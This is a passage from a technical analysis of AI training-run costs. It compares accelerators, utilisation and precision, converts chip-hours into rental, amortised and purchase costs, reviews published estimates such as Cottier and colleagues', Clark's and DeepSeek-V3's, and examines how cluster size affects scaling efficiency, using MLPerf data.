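| Accelerator | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Chip-hours at 40% | FP8 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Chip-hours at 35% | Evidence for utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
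| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 22 million | None | None | SemiAnalysis estimate for GPT-4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 7.0 million | 1,979 | 4.0 million | SemiAnalysis and Meta |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 7.0 million | 1,979 | 4.0 million | Assumed equal to the H100 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 3.1 million | 4,500 | 1.8 million | Nvidia's own tests only |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 2.8 million | 5,000 | 1.6 million | Nvidia's own tests only |
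| Google Ironwood TPU | Not used here | Not used here | 4,600 | 1.7 million | No independent figure |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 650 | 10.7 million | 1,300 | 6.1 million | No independent figure |
| AMD MI355X | 2,500 | 2.8 million | 5,000 | 1.6 million | No independent figure |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | 8.7 million | None | None | No independent figure |

The 16-bit speeds of the H200, B200 and GB200 come from *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024). For the AMD and Huawei chips, the table uses the manufacturers' ratings, rounded.

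The news site gentic.news lists Trainium2 at about 1,300 trillion FLOP per second in BF16. The BF16 label is almost certainly wrong, because Amazon rates a server with 16 of these chips at 20,800 trillion in FP8, which is 1,300 trillion per chip. Using 1,300 trillion as the BF16 speed would give 5.3 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, half the correct figure.

The last four rows are guesses about utilisation and could easily be wrong by half in either direction. Google trains its own leading models on TPUs, so high utilisation on them is clearly possible, but this is little evidence of what an outside customer would achieve. AMD's chip matches the GB200's peak speed on paper, but its software has been tuned less for large training runs. MLPerf lets manufacturers compare chips on the same tasks, but its coverage is uneven. Nvidia says it was the only company to submit results for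 every test in the latest round, MLPerf Training 6.0.

The H100's row changes considerably under different assumptions. In BF16, the chip needs 5.2 million chip-hours at the benchmark's 54 per cent and 7.6 million at Meta's overall 37 per cent. In FP8, the figure rises from 4.0 million to about 8.2 million at the 17 per cent that Nvidia measured for DeepSeek-V3.

### H100-equivalents

Analysts often have to add up different types of chip, for example to compare the computing power of two companies. They convert each type into H100-equivalents:

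H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Both speeds should be at the same precision. By this formula, 1,000 GB200s are about 2,500 H100-equivalents. The unit also works for time, so the BF16 run in the table takes 7.0 million H100-equivalent hours on any chip at the same utilisation.

The conversion depends on precision when one chip does not support a format. The A100 and the Ascend 910C have no FP8 mode, so for a developer who would train in FP8 on H100s, they are worth only half as much:

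| Chip | H100-equivalents for a BF16 run | H100-equivalents for an FP8 run | Measured speed relative to an H100 in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.16 (the A100 stays in BF16) | No figure |
| Ascend 910C | 0.81 | 0.40 (the 910C stays in 16 bits) | No figure |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No figure |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 on DeepSeek-V3 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 on Llama 3.1 405B, 3.1 on DeepSeek-V3 |

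A company with 100,000 Ascend 910Cs therefore has 40,000 H100-equivalents if its competitors train in FP8 and 81,000 if they don't.

The unit also ignores memory and the links between chips. An H200 counts as exactly one H100, even though 77 H200s can hold a 10.8-terabyte model that needs 135 H100s. The B200 and GB200 have nearly the same peak speed, but the GB200 is 1.4 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3, largely because its fast links connect 72 GPUs instead of eight. For a particular run, the ratio of useful speeds on a similar model is a better conversion factor than the ratio of peak speeds. A developer planning to train a mixture-of-experts model would count a GB200 as about three H100s, or somewhat fewer if newer software has sped up the H100 since Nvidia's test.

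## Turning chip-hours into dollars

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.0 million H100-hours in BF16 at 40 per cent utilisation. An analyst can price those hours as rental cost, as depreciation on hardware the developer owns, or as the full purchase price of the cluster.

| Method | Formula | Question it answers | Price of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental | chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour | What does the run cost a developer without hardware? | $16.5 million |
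| Amortised ownership plus electricity | chip-hours × (price per installed chip ÷ hours of useful life + electricity per chip-hour) | What does the run cost a developer that owns the chips and keeps them busy? | About $9 million |
| Full purchase | number of chips × price per installed chip | How much money does it take to own the cluster? | About $330 million |

### Renting

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives a price of $2.35 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026. At that price, which held only in early 2026, the run's 7.0 million chip-hours cost $16.5 million.

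SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and customers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. Advertised prices are easier to find but less reliable, because most rental business is done through privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer and providers seldom change their posted rates. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Using the advertised rate would have overstated the cost of the run by 29 per cent.

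The contract price also requires renting the chips for a full year. A cluster of 8,192 H100s would finish the run in 36 days, but renting it for a year at $2.35 costs $169 million. The run costs $16.5 million only if the developer has other work for the chips for the rest of the year or can find someone to take them over. (SemiAnalysis has heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters.) A developer could also rent 800 chips for a year for the same $16.5 million, but the run would take all twelve months.

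### Owning

The second method charges the run for the part of the hardware's life that it uses. Suppose an installed H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and the network, and works for four years, or 35,040 hours. Each chip-hour then uses $1.14 worth of hardware, and the run's 7.0 million chip-hours use $8.0 million worth.

Electricity needs a separate calculation:

electricity per chip-hour = maximum power of the chip × factor for the rest of the cluster × average load × factor for cooling and power supply × price per kilowatt-hour

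In its estimate for Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplies an H100's 700 watts by 2.03 to include the other hardware, by 75 per cent for the average load and by 1.2 for building overhead, which gives 1.28 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. At that rate the run uses 9 gigawatt-hours, the same as the figure from SemiAnalysis's Llama benchmark. The electricity costs about $750,000 at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US average that Epoch AI uses in its model of data center costs. Hardware and electricity together cost $8.7 million.

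The $40,000 is an assumption, and published prices imply a wide range around it. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (2025) says that a DGX H100, Nvidia's eight-chip node, can cost more than $200,000, or $25,000 per chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the H200 version at about $450,000, or $56,000 per chip. Adding 23 per cent for the network between nodes raises these figures to $31,000 and $69,000 per chip, which would put the cost of the run between $7 million and $15 million. The upper end is probably too high for H100s, because it is based on the price of the H200.

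Dividing the purchase price by four years ignores interest. Epoch AI's data center model instead uses the annual payment that would repay the purchase with interest, which is 24 per cent of the price of servers and networks. That is close to the 25 per cent a year from dividing by four. The assumed life of the hardware matters more. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center full of GB200s costs $8.5 billion a year, but about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

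The formula also assumes that the chips are always in use. If they were in use only 70 per cent of the time over the four years, the run's share of the hardware cost would rise from $8.0 million to $11.4 million.

The $8.7 million also excludes the building, its staff and its taxes. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model, which used DGX H100s, included all of these and came to $10.8 million a year per megawatt of server power. An eight-chip DGX H100 draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a megawatt supplies about 784 chips, and each chip costs $1.57 an hour. At that rate the run costs $11 million. The $11 million figure is better for a developer that has to build its own data center, while the $8.7 million is easier to compare with published estimates, which usually exclude the building.

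### Buying the cluster

At $40,000 each, 8,192 chips cost $328 million to buy. A cluster twice as large would cost twice as much and finish the run in 18 days, so the purchase price, unlike the rental and amortised costs, depends on how quickly the developer wants the model.

Housing the cluster adds to the cost. The 8,192 chips need about 10.4 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, the cluster costs $460 million, including $313 million for hardware, which is close to the $328 million above. Epoch AI's more recent estimate, in *The finances of AI*, is $38 billion per gigawatt, which would lower the total to about $400 million.

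### Why the prices differ so much

The purchase price is 38 times the amortised cost because the run uses only 36 days, or 2.4 per cent, of the cluster's four-year life. Under the ownership method, the hardware cost is therefore 2.4 per cent of $328 million, or $8.0 million. When the run ends, the owner can still use the cluster or rent it out.

A renter pays more per hour than an owner because the price also covers the provider's other costs. Of the $2.35 hourly rental price, about $1.14 pays for the hardware and 11 cents for electricity. Based on Epoch AI's model, about 32 cents more covers the building, staff, taxes and the rest of the cost of capital. That leaves roughly 78 cents for the provider's idle hours, other expenses and profit. The split is approximate because it combines two sets of assumptions.

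Whether buying is worthwhile depends on how much work the developer has for the chips after the run. Owning a chip saves $2.24 an hour compared with renting, after paying for electricity, so a $40,000 chip pays for itself after about 17,900 hours, or two years of continuous use. The building and other running costs would lengthen that period.

Rental cost is the right basis for forecasting who could train such a model only if chips are available to rent. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for a customer who wanted only 64. A newcomer who needed 8,192 would have had to sign a long contract or buy the hardware, either of which would have required far more than $16.5 million. The difference hardly matters to a large developer. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly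 $10 billion, or about $16.5 million every four hours.

### How Cottier and colleagues priced earlier models

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates the cost of training 41 models that were among the ten with the most training compute when they were released. The data end in December 2023, so the dollar figures are out of date, but the method is still useful.

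They start with the price of the hardware. If they know only the price of a bare chip, they multiply it by 1.64 to include the rest of the server. This is the average ratio of server price per chip to bare chip price for three generations of Nvidia chips. They then add 23 per cent for the network between nodes, because that network makes up about 19 per cent of the total cost of Nvidia's reference design for an H100 cluster (1 ÷ 0.81 = 1.23). With these factors, $40,000 per installed chip corresponds to about $20,000 for the bare chip.

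Next they reduce the price for age. They assume that hardware loses value as fast as new chips improve in performance per dollar, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

value at the start of training = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

After one year a chip is worth 72 per cent of what it cost. The run then pays for the value lost while it is under way:

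amortised cost = value at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.322 (0.14 × ln 10) is the share of its value a chip would lose in a year if the initial rate continued.

For example, Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's training hardware cost $800 million to buy. The A100s had been available for about 1.75 years when training began in 2022, so they were worth 57 per cent of the purchase price, or $455 million. Over the 90 to 100 days of training that SemiAnalysis estimates, they would have lost about 8.4 per cent of that remaining value, or $38 million. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of the training cost, which includes electricity, is $40 million.

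Applied to 7.0 million H100-hours at $40,000 per chip, the formula gives $10.3 million for new hardware and $7.5 million for hardware a year old. By late 2026, nearly four years after H100s reached customers, it gives only about $3 million. That is too low, because the formula values such a chip at about $12,000, but in March 2026 it could earn $20,600 a year in rent. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. Cottier and colleagues' formula works when old chips lose value steadily, but can badly understate the cost of using them when chips are scarce. A developer that could rent out its own cluster gives up that income by training on it, which is a good reason to report the rental price in that case too.

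Their main results are:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, amortised hardware and electricity | $40 million |
| Gemini Ultra (Google), amortised hardware and electricity | $30 million |
| Growth in amortised cost of the largest runs since 2016 | 2.4× a year (90 per cent interval 2.0–2.9×) |
| Growth in cost at cloud rental prices | 2.5× a year (2.1–3.1×) |
| Average split of the amortised cost | 44% chips, 29% rest of the server, 17% network, 9% electricity |

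Cost estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average as those based on amortisation. Cottier and colleagues prefer amortisation for frontier models because the developers usually own their hardware or have private deals. For the cloud estimates, they used three-year commitment rates because quotes they had requested showed that real prices could be much lower than listed ones.

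The Gemini figure is less certain than the GPT-4 figure because Google does not sell its TPUs. Cottier and colleagues valued the latest TPU in their data at about $5,200, the geometric mean of its estimated manufacturing cost ($2,200) and the estimated price of a GPU with equal performance ($12,100). Excluding all models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate to about 3× a year.

They give individual amortised estimates for GPU-trained models a 90 per cent interval of 0.3 to 4 times the central value. For a central value of $8.7 million, the interval would run from $2.6 million to $35 million, a range that contains the rental price. Much of that uncertainty comes from not knowing the chip-hours, which this example takes as given.

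The cost estimates could be checked against developers' own figures for only two models. For OPT-175B, Meta's reproduction of GPT-3, the training logbook gives $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, the final run cost an estimated $1.2 million or so, based on its share of the project's energy use. The rental method gave $2.0 million and the amortised method $0.8 million to $0.9 million. The amortised estimate was too low for both models, by more than half for OPT.

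### More recent estimates

Cottier and colleagues expected the cost of the most expensive run to grow 2.4× a year from GPT-4's $40 million, reaching about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, from July 2025, cost $490 million to train, which was ahead of that trend. It got the same total from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour and from the cost of owning and powering the chips, so the two methods do not always differ by a factor of two. Dividing $490 million by the estimated 246 million H100-hours gives $1.99 an hour, and at that rate the 10^25 run would cost $14 million. The chip-hour estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI.

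Evidence since then is mixed. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's database, updated to July 2026, shows the most expensive run at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost after inflation, while the 2.4× trend would have predicted about 18 times. But the database only includes models with enough public information for a cost estimate, and developers of the newest models disclose little. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts cost growth higher, at 3.5× a year. This is consistent with its other figures, since dividing the 5× annual growth in frontier training compute by the 1.49× growth in performance per dollar gives about 3.4×.

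Cottier and colleagues' formula could instead use the newer growth rate for performance per dollar, 0.17 orders of magnitude a year rather than 0.14. New H100s would then lose value faster, and the run's amortised hardware cost would rise from $10.3 million to $12.5 million.

### Clark's estimate for 10^25 FLOP

Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) priced the EU threshold directly. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed an H100 running in FP8 at 40 per cent utilisation and a bulk price of $2 an hour. Rounding the peak speed to 2,000 trillion operations per second, he calculated

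10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) = 3.47 million chip-hours

and a cost of $6.94 million. (The line for this step on his page divides 10^26 by mistake, but the result is correct for 10^25.) He then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster problems, which gave $10.4 million.

His first figure is well under half of the $16.5 million rental price. Most of the difference comes from FP8, which halves the chip-hours, and the rest from the lower price. His 40 per cent was also optimistic for 2024. Patel and Nishball expected very large models to reach at most 35 per cent in FP8 that year.

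The factor of 1.5 is a rule of thumb. Ordinary interruptions took less than a tenth of the time on Llama 3, so most of the allowance has to cover larger setbacks, such as a run that goes wrong and has to start again.

Clark also assumed an A100 price of 80 cents an hour and 60 per cent utilisation, a figure he labels "anecdata". On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP would cost $11.9 million. At the 40 to 44 per cent utilisation that SemiAnalysis estimated for GPT-4, it would cost $16 million to $18 million.

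### DeepSeek's figure for V3

In its DeepSeek-V3 technical report (December 2024), DeepSeek estimated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The estimate uses the rental formula with a round market price, so it does not show what DeepSeek paid for its chips.

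The figure is low next to the estimates for GPT-4, but the run was also much smaller. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. At the same cost per operation, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost $17 million, almost the same as the rental price for the H100 run. DeepSeek paid an ordinary price per operation but saved money because a mixture of experts and careful engineering let it train a model of that quality with fewer operations.

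DeepSeek's report says the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. Many readers still took the figure for the cost of developing the model.

### Costs outside the final run

The estimates differ in what they include besides the final run:

| Cost | Clark | DeepSeek-V3 | Cottier and colleagues, 41 models | Cottier and colleagues, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
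| Failed runs | A 1.5× allowance | No | No | Yes |
| Experiments | No | No | No | Yes |
| Research staff | No | No | No | Yes |
| Buying data | No | No | No | No |

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They assumed that experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this range is thin. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added 14 per cent to its compute, while OPT-175B's developers put their total at roughly twice the compute of the largest run. Cottier and colleagues estimated GPT-4's amortised hardware cost over all of development at $90 million.

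Company accounts suggest an even larger multiple. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of their released models' final runs. The final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, published their spending when they listed on the stock exchange.

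If the $16.5 million run took up similar shares, its developer would spend $73 million to $172 million on research compute. Charging all of that to one model would be wrong, because the spending also pays for basic research and for models that are never released. The shares are also uncertain. Denain and Wu price the final runs using the cost identity, mostly with 15 to 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For 10^25 FLOP in BF16, the extremes of those ranges give $12 million and $56 million.

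Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier could skip much of the experimentation by copying what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. The question matters when using the price of a run to predict who will train one, because a developer repeating a published recipe may have to pay for little more than the final run, while one looking for a better recipe will spend several times as much.

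Staff are the other large cost. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total, including pay in company stock. The percentage was highest for Gemini Ultra, which had 941 named contributors and cheap in-house chips. To estimate staff costs, the researchers assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the model and earned the equivalent of $330,000 a year.

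In the example, the median allowance for other compute raises the cost from $8.7 million for the final run to $19 million. If staff make up 29 to 49 per cent of the total, the model costs $27 million to $38 million to develop, three to four times as much as its final run. Compute is still the largest item, which is consistent with company-wide spending. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spend more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined.

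None of these estimates includes the price of data, which Cottier and colleagues list among the potentially significant costs they leave out. Text from public web pages may cost a developer little, but filtering it well takes staff and compute, and licensed or specially written text costs money. Patel and Han's experiments showed that better data can substitute for compute, so a developer with a fixed budget may do better to spend some of it on data instead of more chip-hours.

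## Finding the cheapest accelerator and number of nodes

The $16.5 million rental estimate is for H100s in BF16 at 40 per cent utilisation. A developer that can choose its hardware would compare this with the cost on other accelerators, at other precisions and with other numbers of nodes, then take the cheapest option that would finish the run on time.

### The search

1. Fix the target, which here is 10^25 quality-adjusted FLOP, together with the size of the model and a deadline.
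2. Drop any accelerator that the developer cannot get in time or that lacks the memory for the model.
3. For each remaining accelerator, calculate the smallest number of nodes that meets the deadline. Consider that number and larger ones.
4. For each combination, calculate quality-adjusted FLOP per dollar = 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation × η × χ ÷ price per chip-hour.
5. Divide the target by each result to get a cost, and take the lowest.

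H100s in BF16 at $2.35 an hour deliver 6.1 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and dividing 10^25 by that gives the $16.5 million.

In a single cluster η is 1, and χ depends on the model and its training text, not on the chips. Once a developer has chosen the model and text, the ranking of accelerators therefore depends only on speed, utilisation and price. The quality factors affect the ranking if training is spread across distant sites, or if a chip's memory leads the developer to choose a different model.

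Memory seldom rules out a chip at this scale. SemiAnalysis gives a figure of 10.8 terabytes for 1.8 trillion parameters, or 6 bytes per parameter. At that rate, the compute-optimal model for 10^25 FLOP, which has 312 billion parameters, needs about 1.9 terabytes. That fits in the memory of 24 H100s or 14 H200s, and any cluster that could finish the run within a year has hundreds of chips.

The deadline is a much tighter constraint. These are the smallest clusters of eight-chip nodes that would finish in 60 days, with the usual 40 per cent utilisation in BF16 and 35 per cent in FP8:

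| Accelerator | Nodes in BF16 | Nodes in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1,933 | Not supported |
| H100 or H200 | 610 | 349 |
| B200 | 268 | 154 |

Software can automate this step, but its answer is accurate only if it assumes a realistic utilisation. *MLSYSIM* (2026) describes a program for modelling AI infrastructure and applies it to a 70-billion-parameter model with a budget of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The program prices a 30-day run on 512 H100s at $0.44 million, spreading a purchase price of $30,000 per chip over three years. For a 14-day deadline, it selects 1,024 H100s.

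If the run is to use the whole budget, each chip must perform 1.6 × 10^15 useful FLOP per second. That is 82 per cent of the H100's FP8 peak, more than twice the utilisation that very large runs reach. At 35 per cent utilisation, meeting the 14-day deadline would take about 2,400 chips, and a cost estimate that assumed 82 per cent would be too low by a factor of more than two.

### The break-even price ratio

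Comparing two accelerators doesn't require pricing the whole run. A run of C operations on chip A costs C × price of A ÷ (3,600 × speed of A × utilisation of A). Setting this equal to the cost on chip B cancels C and the 3,600:

break-even price ratio = (speed of A × utilisation of A) ÷ (speed of B × utilisation of B)

Chip A is cheaper if its price, divided by the price of B, is below this ratio.

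At equal precision and utilisation, the ratio for an A100 against an H100 is 312 ÷ 989, or 32 per cent. The ratio is the same for whole nodes. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) lists 1.25 × 10^15 multiply-and-add pairs per second for Nvidia's eight-chip A100 node and 3.96 × 10^15 for its H100 node.

Using the H100's contract price of $2.35 in March 2026, the ratio gives the highest rent at which each of the other chips would have been worth taking in that month:

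| Accelerator | Break-even rent if all chips use BF16 | Break-even rent if chips that support FP8 use it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.74 | $0.42 |
| H200 | $2.35 | $2.35 |
| B200 | $5.35 | $5.34 |

Using FP8 hardly changes the B200's break-even rent, because FP8 doubles the peak speed of both the B200 and the H100. The A100 has no FP8 mode, so its break-even rent falls by more than 40%.

That can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in the same month a developer received quotes of $0.60 for an A100, $2.60 for an H200 and $4.50 for a B200. These three prices are invented, but the H100 price is real.

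| Accelerator | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP in BF16 | Cost of 10^25 FLOP in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.60 | $13.4 million | $13.4 million (stays in BF16) |
| H100 | $2.35 | $16.5 million | $9.4 million |
| H200 | $2.60 | $18.3 million | $10.4 million |
| B200 | $4.50 | $13.9 million | $7.9 million |

The A100 is the cheapest choice for a BF16 run and the most expensive if the other chips use FP8. A run costs more on the H200 than on the H100 in both columns because the H200 has the same peak speed and a higher price. Its larger, faster memory would have to raise BF16 utilisation from 40 to about 44 per cent to make up the difference.

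Clark's 2024 prices, 80 cents an hour for an A100 and $2 for an H100, show the same reversal. The A100's price is 40 per cent of the H100's, above the break-even ratio of 32 per cent, so at equal utilisation the H100 is cheaper even in BF16, at $14.0 million against $17.8 million. But Clark assumed 60 per cent utilisation for the A100 and 40 per cent for the H100, which raises the break-even ratio to 47 per cent and makes the A100 cheaper in BF16. His estimate for the H100 was lower than for the A100 only because he assumed the H100 would use FP8.

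A 10 per cent error in the utilisation of either chip shifts the break-even price by about 10 per cent, so measured speeds are better than peak speeds where they are available. In Nvidia's tests on DeepSeek-V3, the B200 was 2.1 times as fast as an H100, which lowers the B200's break-even rent to about $4.94.

Chips of the same generation with similar names can also differ in speed. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the benchmarking firm KRAI, which took part in the round, reports that Nvidia GH200s on the British supercomputer Isambard AI took 30 to 35 per cent longer to fine-tune a language model than the same number of H200s. KRAI attributes most of the gap to the GH200s' lower power draw (about 510 watts, against 700 for the H200s). For that job, GH200s would be cheaper only if they rented for less than about three-quarters of the price of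 H200s.

There is little data on some accelerators. AMD's statement in the same collection describes its first MLPerf Training result on more than one node, in which 512 MI300X chips trained an image generator. That gives little indication of how well thousands of them would train a large language model, so a careful buyer would want a price well below break-even before choosing them.

For a developer that already owns older chips, the price per chip-hour is the electricity plus any rent it gives up by not leasing them out. If nobody would rent its A100s, it pays only for power, which costs about 11 cents an hour for an H100 and less for an A100. The old chips could then be the cheapest option, even compared with training in FP8 on newer ones.

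### What the number of nodes changes

At constant utilisation the number of chip-hours is fixed, and a larger cluster only finishes sooner:

| H100s | Nodes | Days for 10^25 FLOP | Rental cost at $2.35 | Purchase cost at $40,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 286 | $16.5 million | $41 million |
| 8,192 | 1,024 | 36 | $16.5 million | $328 million |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 18 | $16.5 million | $655 million |

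The purchase cost rises with the number of chips, but the rental cost rises only if the larger cluster wastes more of its time or needs a more expensive network. Bigger clusters usually need more layers of switches, but these have a modest effect on price. If the network added 30 per cent to the price of the servers, instead of the 23 per cent that Cottier and colleagues use, the hardware would cost 6 per cent more.

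If only cost matters, the search therefore always picks the smallest cluster that meets the deadline, whether the developer rents or buys. Developers choose larger clusters because finishing early is valuable. A run on 1,024 H100s would finish 250 days later than the same run on 8,192. If algorithms improve threefold a year, competitors starting with the newest methods after those 250 days would need less than half the compute to train an equally good model.

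The number of GPUs per node also varies. The GB300 systems in the latest benchmarks have four, while the H100 systems have eight, so 1,024 nodes contain 4,096 GB300s or 8,192 H100s. Chip count is therefore a better measure of cluster size than node count.

### How much speed large clusters lose

Scaling efficiency is the useful speed per chip in a larger cluster divided by that in a smaller one. The rental cost of a given training run is inversely proportional to scaling efficiency, so at 90 per cent efficiency the run costs 11 per cent more on the larger cluster.

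There are two ways to measure it. In weak scaling, each chip keeps the same amount of text per training step, so the whole cluster processes a bigger batch as it grows. In strong scaling, the batch stays the same and each chip gets less to do. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, measured both at Nvidia on up to 12,288 GB300s. They used an internal mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 130 billion are active. At the speeds they measured, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take:

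| GB300s | Sequences per step | Useful speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 1,079 | 2.57 million | 26 |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 1,084 | 2.56 million | 13 |
| 6,144 | 12,288 | 1,156 | 2.40 million | 16 |
| 12,288 | 12,288 | 1,060 | 2.62 million | 9 |

Weak scaling from 4,096 to 12,288 chips was 98.2 per cent efficient. Strong scaling from 6,144 to 12,288 chips was 91.7 per cent efficient, so doubling the number of chips nearly halved the length of the run but raised its cost by 9 per cent.

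The loss in weak scaling is small because of how the software divides the work. It splits most of the parameters that every token uses across 64 chips in one rack, where links carry 900 gigabytes per second per chip, compared with a nominal 100 between racks. It spreads the experts over 512 chips. Each chip fetches the parameters it lacks shortly before using them, while it does other calculations. Adding chips adds copies of the model, which only have to exchange updates once per step. If the cluster doubles but the batch stays fixed, each chip does half as much arithmetic between exchanges, so the exchanges take up a larger share of its time.

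Weak scaling looks better partly because it doesn't measure what the model learns. Each step uses the batch to estimate which way to move the parameters. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, more text barely improves the estimate, so the extra operations are partly wasted. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the best public work suggests that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Epoch AI extrapolates to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a training set of 2,000 trillion tokens.

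By the same rule, the Nvidia model would have a critical batch size of about 88 million tokens if trained with 10^25 FLOP, or about 13 trillion tokens. The largest runs in the table used slightly more, about 100 million tokens per step. The rule is rough, but it suggests using the strong-scaling figure for a 10^25 FLOP run on much more than 10,000 of these chips.

### The latest MLPerf results

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Its times therefore include any extra text that a model needs because the batch is too large, as well as any slowdown of the chips. In the June 2026 round, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 on three sizes of GB300 cluster. The times give these totals:

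| GB300s | Nodes | Minutes | Chip-hours | Cost relative to the smallest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 512 | 5.54 | 189 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 3.09 | 211 | 1.12 |
| 8,192 | 2,048 | 2.02 | 276 | 1.46 |

Quadrupling the number of chips made training 2.7 times as fast, an efficiency of 69 per cent. CoreWeave called this "near-linear scaling efficiency" in its statement to MLCommons. The first doubling raised the cost of training by 12 per cent, and the second raised it by another 31 per cent.

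Other results in the round fall in the same range. Cisco reports an efficiency of 76 to 80 per cent each time it doubled the number of GPUs for pre-training, but its models were small (Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20B), so each chip had little work to do between data exchanges. Nvidia reports 7.07 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GB200s. In the November 2025 round, it reported 10 minutes on 5,120 chips of the same generation, so 1.6 times as many chips were 1.4 times as fast. That is an efficiency of 88 per cent, though software improvements between the two rounds probably inflate this figure.

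These losses are probably higher than those in a 10^25 FLOP run. The benchmarks last a few minutes, and companies set up their largest entries to finish as fast as possible, even if that uses more chip-hours. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single 72-chip rack in MLPerf's open division, which allows different training settings. Its first run took 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the gradual start to training, cut that to 158 minutes, and also using a smaller batch cut it to 50 minutes.

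If HPE used all 72 chips, the 50-minute run took about 60 chip-hours. CoreWeave used 667 chip-hours to reach the benchmark's quality target, running 4,096 GB300s for 9.77 minutes. The settings differ too much to measure scaling cleanly, but the comparison shows that the choice of batch size and warm-up can account for much of a benchmark time. A run lasting weeks can use a batch size that suits the model.

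Losses measured in longer or steadier runs are better guides for planning. Meta's utilisation fell from 43 per cent on 8,192 H100s to 41 per cent on 16,384, a scaling efficiency of 95 per cent. Nvidia kept 98.5 per cent of its performance per chip when it expanded a DeepSeek-V3 run from 256 to 1,024 chips. A loss of 2 to 10 per cent per doubling seems reasonable for up to about 16,000 chips.

Software can matter more than the size of the cluster. Nvidia reports that three months of work on its software raised the speed of a GB300 on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP per second, which would cut the cost of a run by 21 per cent. Among other changes, the engineers rebalanced the groups of chips that handle different layers so that they spent less time waiting for each other. Fan and colleagues found a similar gain of 27 to 31 per cent over a well-tuned conventional setup, on a shortened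 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A search based on last year's speeds may therefore lead to the wrong chip, particularly if one manufacturer's software has improved faster than another's.

### How far a run can be compressed

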